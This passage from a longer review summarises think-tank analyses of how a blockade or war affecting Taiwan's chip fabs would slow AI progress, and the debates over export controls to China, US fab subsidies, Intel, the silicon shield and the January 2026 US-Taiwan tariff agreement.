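AI also improves through better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. VerWey argued that this progress had hidden the industry's hardware problem. He cited an OpenAI finding that, after about seven years of progress, researchers could match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition system from 2012, with 44 times less computing power than it originally took. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made the hardware only 11 times cheaper.

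At that pace, algorithms would become about three times as efficient during a two-year crisis. The 120 units in the example could then do as much as 360 units could at the start. Without a crisis, companies would have reached that level after about one year, with 200 units and somewhat better algorithms. Two years into the crisis, they would be about one year behind in what their chips could achieve, although 1.8 years behind in the number of chips.

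This is probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips to develop and test new algorithms. The AlexNet result also measures the computing power needed to match an old system, which may be a poor guide to how much is needed to build a better one. In another of VerWey's examples, training a system on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, became about eight times faster, going from 6.2 minutes in 2018 to 47 seconds in 2020. The number of AI chips used rose from 640 to 4,096, or 6.4 times as many, so most of the improvement came from using more chips.

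Companies would also have to divide the chips they had between training new models and serving customers. A laboratory could keep training on schedule by using chips that would otherwise serve customers. The most capable models might then improve almost as fast as before, while the public paid more for AI or had less access to it. Putting customers first would delay the next generation of models.

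The existing estimates cover the whole economy or the chip industry, and don't separate out AI. Cancian and his co-authors cite forecasts that a blockade would cost the world between $2 trillion and $5 trillion in a year, and that a war could cost $10 trillion. They also write that building fabs comparable to TSMC's elsewhere "could take a decade", but don't explain how they reached that figure. That delay would matter most if a war destroyed the Taiwanese fabs or left them under Chinese control. If the fabs survived a blockade, they could start supplying chips again much sooner.

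## What do they think should be done, and where do they disagree?

CSET and CSIS analysts mostly recommend some mix of three policies: keeping chipmaking machines out of China, building more fabs in the United States, and helping Taiwan remain a strong supplier. They disagree about how much production can realistically move off the island. Two analysts also worry that US policy, by cutting China off from Taiwan's chips, gives Beijing more reason to attack.

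### Keeping chipmaking machines out of China

In his 2019 memo for CSET, Khan argued that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan should stop selling China advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. The ban would cover ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and the next best kind, immersion machines, which only ASML and Nikon of Japan make. Immersion machines can print chips from 45 nm down to 7 nm. Khan said that without either kind, Chinese fabs would eventually manage 90 nm chips at best, which are far too old for AI. He thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years, mainly because its engineers lacked know-how that is learned only on the job.

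He also expected the controls to have drawbacks. ASML and Nikon could lose sales in China, which provided 15% of ASML's revenue and 28% of Nikon's. Suppliers might move to countries without controls, and China might retaliate.

Khan wanted China to depend on imported American and allied chips for its most demanding AI work. Khan and Flynn (2020) argued for the same policy more fully in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* combined that policy with measures to strengthen chipmaking in the United States and allied democracies.

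The US government later restricted sales of the chips themselves as well. Gregory Allen of CSIS defended both kinds of control before a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he called computing power "almost certainly the largest single advantage" the United States has over China. Without the ban on chip exports, he said, China might well have been the first country to build a cluster of a million AI chips. He quoted the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had said his problem was the chip bans and never money.

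In this testimony, Allen treated TSMC as a way for Washington to apply pressure. In 2019, Huawei launched an AI chip made on TSMC's 7 nm process, the year before Nvidia began selling its first 7 nm AI chip. New US rules temporarily cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Allen did not discuss what the United States would lose if TSMC's fabs stopped.

Critics of export controls say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Allen accepts that the controls made China want to do this more, but he thinks it would have tried anyway. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time on replacing American technology, although no significant US controls applied to the company yet. China also came to dominate solar cells without any export controls to provoke it.

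Khan's forecast has held up only in part. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect China's several hundred older lithography machines to print millions of high-end processors this year, so Chinese fabs are far from limited to 90 nm chips. But Khan had wanted to block immersion machines as well as the newest ones, and China could keep buying older equipment. His prediction about Chinese-made lithography looks more accurate. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) discusses a reported Chinese prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which reportedly won't be commercially viable before 2030.

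### Paying for fabs in the United States

Controls on China do not give American companies another source of chips. In *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, written for CSET, Hunt (2022) worked out what it would cost to make enough chips in the United States. He was advising on how to allocate $37 billion under the CHIPS Act, the US subsidy programme for chipmakers, and recommended spending at least $23 billion of it on leading-edge logic chips (5 nm and newer).

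Hunt put Taiwan's share of 5 nm capacity at roughly 85% and the American share at zero. The capacity table in his appendix implies a lower share for Taiwan, about 67% at 4 and 5 nm, but either figure is large enough to support his priority.

The $23 billion comes from estimating American demand for two generations of chips and the subsidy each new fab would need.

| | 3 nm chips, from 2023 | 2 nm chips, from 2025 |
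|---|---|---|
| World demand, in wafers a month | 276,000 | 303,000 |
| US demand (a quarter of the total) | 69,000 | 76,000 |
| Fabs needed, at 35,000 wafers a month each | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Subsidy per fab | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Total subsidy | $10 billion | $13 billion |

Hunt thought these four or so fabs would meet American demand until about 2027. He would have given one to Intel, one to Samsung and two to TSMC, roughly in proportion to American use of each company's chips. The split matters because one company's fabs cannot quickly start making another's chips. If Intel got two fabs and TSMC only one, he calculated, the United States would still rely on Taiwan for half of its TSMC-made chips.

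The AI boom has made Hunt's demand figures out of date. He assumed that world demand for leading-edge capacity would grow by 5% a year, far below the 72% or more in the CSIS report on AI leadership. He also based his split among the three companies on counts of phones, tablets, computers and servers, so a small phone chip counts as much as a large server chip. Four fabs would therefore meet much less of American AI companies' current demand than he expected. The fabs would also need packaging plants nearby, which Arizona still lacks, though Hunt urged Congress to secure them.

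### Whether to bet on Intel

CSIS's *Too Good to Lose*, published in November 2024, argues for an American-owned chipmaker. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that a TSMC or Samsung fab in the United States is not enough, because both companies keep their essential research at home and answer first to their own governments. Intel is the only American company close to making the newest chips, but its foundry business lost around $7 billion in 2023, and it did not expect much revenue from its new fabs until 2027.

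Shivakumar and his co-authors wanted the government to support Intel through that gap if necessary, as it had supported banks and carmakers during the 2008 financial crisis. They noted that it spent about $80 billion on the car industry and recovered all but about $10 billion.

Shivakumar and Wessner repeated the argument in *Back & Forth 2*, a debate with Christina Alfonso, president of the Council on Global Competition and Innovation. Alfonso replied that if the government relies on one company and that company fails, the whole strategy could fail. She preferred to spread the money among several firms and spend more on research.

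Her warning about Intel is reasonable, but most of her alternatives would not reduce dependence on Taiwan. AMD and the start-ups she names, such as Groq and Celestial AI, design chips and need a foundry to make them. GlobalFoundries has American fabs but no longer tries to make the newest chips. Hunt's plan to divide subsidies among Intel, Samsung and TSMC would spread the risk without giving up on leading-edge production.

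New fabs also need customers. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in early 2026 that chip designers have good reasons to stay with TSMC, since moving a chip elsewhere is slow and the result may be worse. In *TSMC Risk*, he predicts that shortages will change their minds sooner than fear of war will. TSMC's spending on new capacity fell in 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips rose sharply. Its chief executive said the $52 billion to $56 billion planned for 2026 would add little capacity before 2028. Thompson thinks AI companies are losing so much revenue for lack of chips that they would profit from helping Samsung or Intel become serious rivals to TSMC, which would also spread production beyond Taiwan.

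### Keeping Taiwan at the centre

William Reinsch and Jack Whitney are more doubtful about moving production. In CSIS's *Silicon Island*, written in late 2024, they conclude that diversifying away from Taiwan altogether "is not feasible". Taiwanese fabs have suppliers, spare parts and repair staff nearby, and engineers move easily between companies. American fabs face higher costs, more regulation and a shortage of skilled workers. Taiwan's government has also pressed TSMC to keep most of its advanced production on the island.

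Reinsch and Whitney want the United States to support Taiwan's chip industry and defences, welcome Taiwanese investment at home, and encourage Taiwanese companies to build in other friendly countries. They criticise Washington for "prioritizing reshoring to the detriment of partners' interests".

Reinsch and Whitney are closer to Hunt than this suggests, because Hunt wanted only enough American fabs to meet American demand, which he put at a quarter of the world's. That would leave most production where it was. They differ from him over what to do first. For AI chips, Hunt's emphasis on American fabs seems more useful than building in other countries, at least judging by the plans Reinsch and Whitney describe. The fabs proposed for Japan, Germany and India could not make a current Nvidia processor. TSMC's plans for Japan went no further than 6 nm, its German fab was to make specialised chips,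 and a Taiwanese-backed plant in India was to make chips of more than 40 nm.

Taiwan's representative office in Washington, which does the work of an embassy, paid for the brief. The brief's conclusions suit Taiwan's government, but much of its reasoning is easy to check against other sources. For example, TSMC itself has reported trouble finding skilled staff, maintaining equipment and adapting to labour laws in Arizona, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*.

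As with the tariff brief, a sponsor with a stake in the subject paid for some of CSIS's other work on chips. *Promoting Semiconductor "Friend-Shoring"* discloses that Samsung, TSMC's main rival, funded the project that produced Thadani and Allen's count of fabs. The long report on Intel had no direct sponsor.

### Whether cutting China off makes an attack more likely

According to the silicon shield theory, China will not attack Taiwan because losing the island's chips would hurt it too much. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of CSET argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that US export controls have weakened this protection.

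China can no longer legally buy the best AI chips TSMC makes, so it would lose less than before if the fabs stopped. The United States would lose a great deal, because its narrow lead in AI depends on those chips. If Chinese leaders believed AI was about to give the United States a decisive advantage, they could slow the country down by stopping the supply of chips from Taiwan.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think this opportunity is temporary. They do not expect the United States to become much less dependent on Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, an attack would do less harm to American AI, so a Chinese government that wanted to cause such harm would have a reason to act before then. Xi Jinping has ordered China's military to be ready to invade by 2027, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028.

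They give several reasons to doubt that AI would decide what China does about Taiwan. Taiwan is above all a political question for the Communist Party. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience raise doubts about its army. Beijing may also think that talk of human-level AI is overblown, since much of its own effort goes into practical uses such as robotics. Their argument therefore depends on what a few Chinese leaders believe about AI, and outsiders have little evidence of that.

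Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not recommend lifting the controls. Bresnick has argued elsewhere, with his colleague Cole McFaul, that relaxing controls on AI chips would harm national security, according to CSET's *Taiwan's Flagship Chip Maker Charts a Future Beyond Taiwan* (2026). He apparently thinks the controls are worth the added danger to Taiwan.

Thompson comes to the opposite conclusion. He would let Nvidia sell chips to China and let Huawei order from TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs. He argues that Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC's fabs without an invasion, and that China would have most to gain from doing so if only the United States had militarily decisive AI. His proposal is close to Khan's original plan, which would have kept China dependent on foreign chips by denying it the machines. Around the start of 2026, the Trump administration took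 a step toward Thompson's proposal by moving to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

Allen's testimony suggests two objections to Thompson's plan. The plan would give China the computing power that Allen considers America's greatest advantage. It also might not keep China dependent for long, because China would keep building its own chip industry while buying foreign chips. Allen compares selling China chips to selling it nuclear submarines, which it would gladly buy and copy while still trying to build its own. Thompson's plan makes most sense to someone who fears the destruction of TSMC more than a China with plenty of AI chips. Neither man estimates how much chip sales would change the chance of an attack.

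Christopher McCallion thinks people exaggerate the role of chips in any decision about war. In an autumn 2022 paper for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, he argues that the fabs are a poor reason to invade. China could not keep them running without machines and materials from the United States and its allies. Hunt had reached the same view at CSET. McCallion also thinks the silicon shield is a weak deterrent, because a government willing to risk war with the United States over unification would not hold back for the sake of chips.

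If McCallion is right, losing access to Taiwan's chips would not make China much more likely to attack. But he considers only whether China might want to capture the fabs or fear losing them. He does not consider whether it might want to deprive the United States of them, the motive that worries Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. He also wrote before the release of ChatGPT and the huge American investment in AI that followed.

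McCallion argues that an American military build-up could push Beijing to attack Taiwan before its chances get worse. He recommends easing tensions with China to give the United States and its allies time to build more fabs.

### What the January 2026 agreement changed

On 15 January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum that uses tariffs to encourage Taiwanese companies to build American fabs. The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* sets out the terms. Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan will guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit for further investment. The general US tariff on Taiwanese goods will be no more than 15%, down from 20%.

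Under separate rules for chips, a Taiwanese company that is building American capacity can import 2.5 times that capacity without paying any future chip duties. Once the project is complete, the limit drops to 1.5 times. A company that built capacity for 100 chips, for example, could then import 150 duty-free. If it sold all 250 in the United States, 60% would be imported. Even a company that builds the American capacity Washington wants could therefore still supply most of its American sales from Taiwan.

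US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States (Kapoor, 2026, *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs*). According to CFR, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called this unrealistic and said that the most advanced manufacturing must start in Taiwan. TSMC has still raised the number of fabs it plans in Arizona from six to as many as 12.

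The duty-free quotas have little direct value until Washington sets the chip duties. It had not set them by June 2026, according to *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), a report from Taiwan's national news agency, CNA. Cheng wanted the two sides to settle the quotas and exemptions before the duties were set, and said that until then, "the later the better". Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reported that the United States also announced a 10% duty on some Taiwanese goods in July. Cheng said this duty was not final because a separate US investigation into Taiwan's manufacturing capacity was still open.

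If the investment arrives on time, it could shorten the period in which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China has the most to gain from an attack. But many people in Taiwan count on their chips to give the United States a reason to defend them, and they fear that American fabs would weaken that reason.
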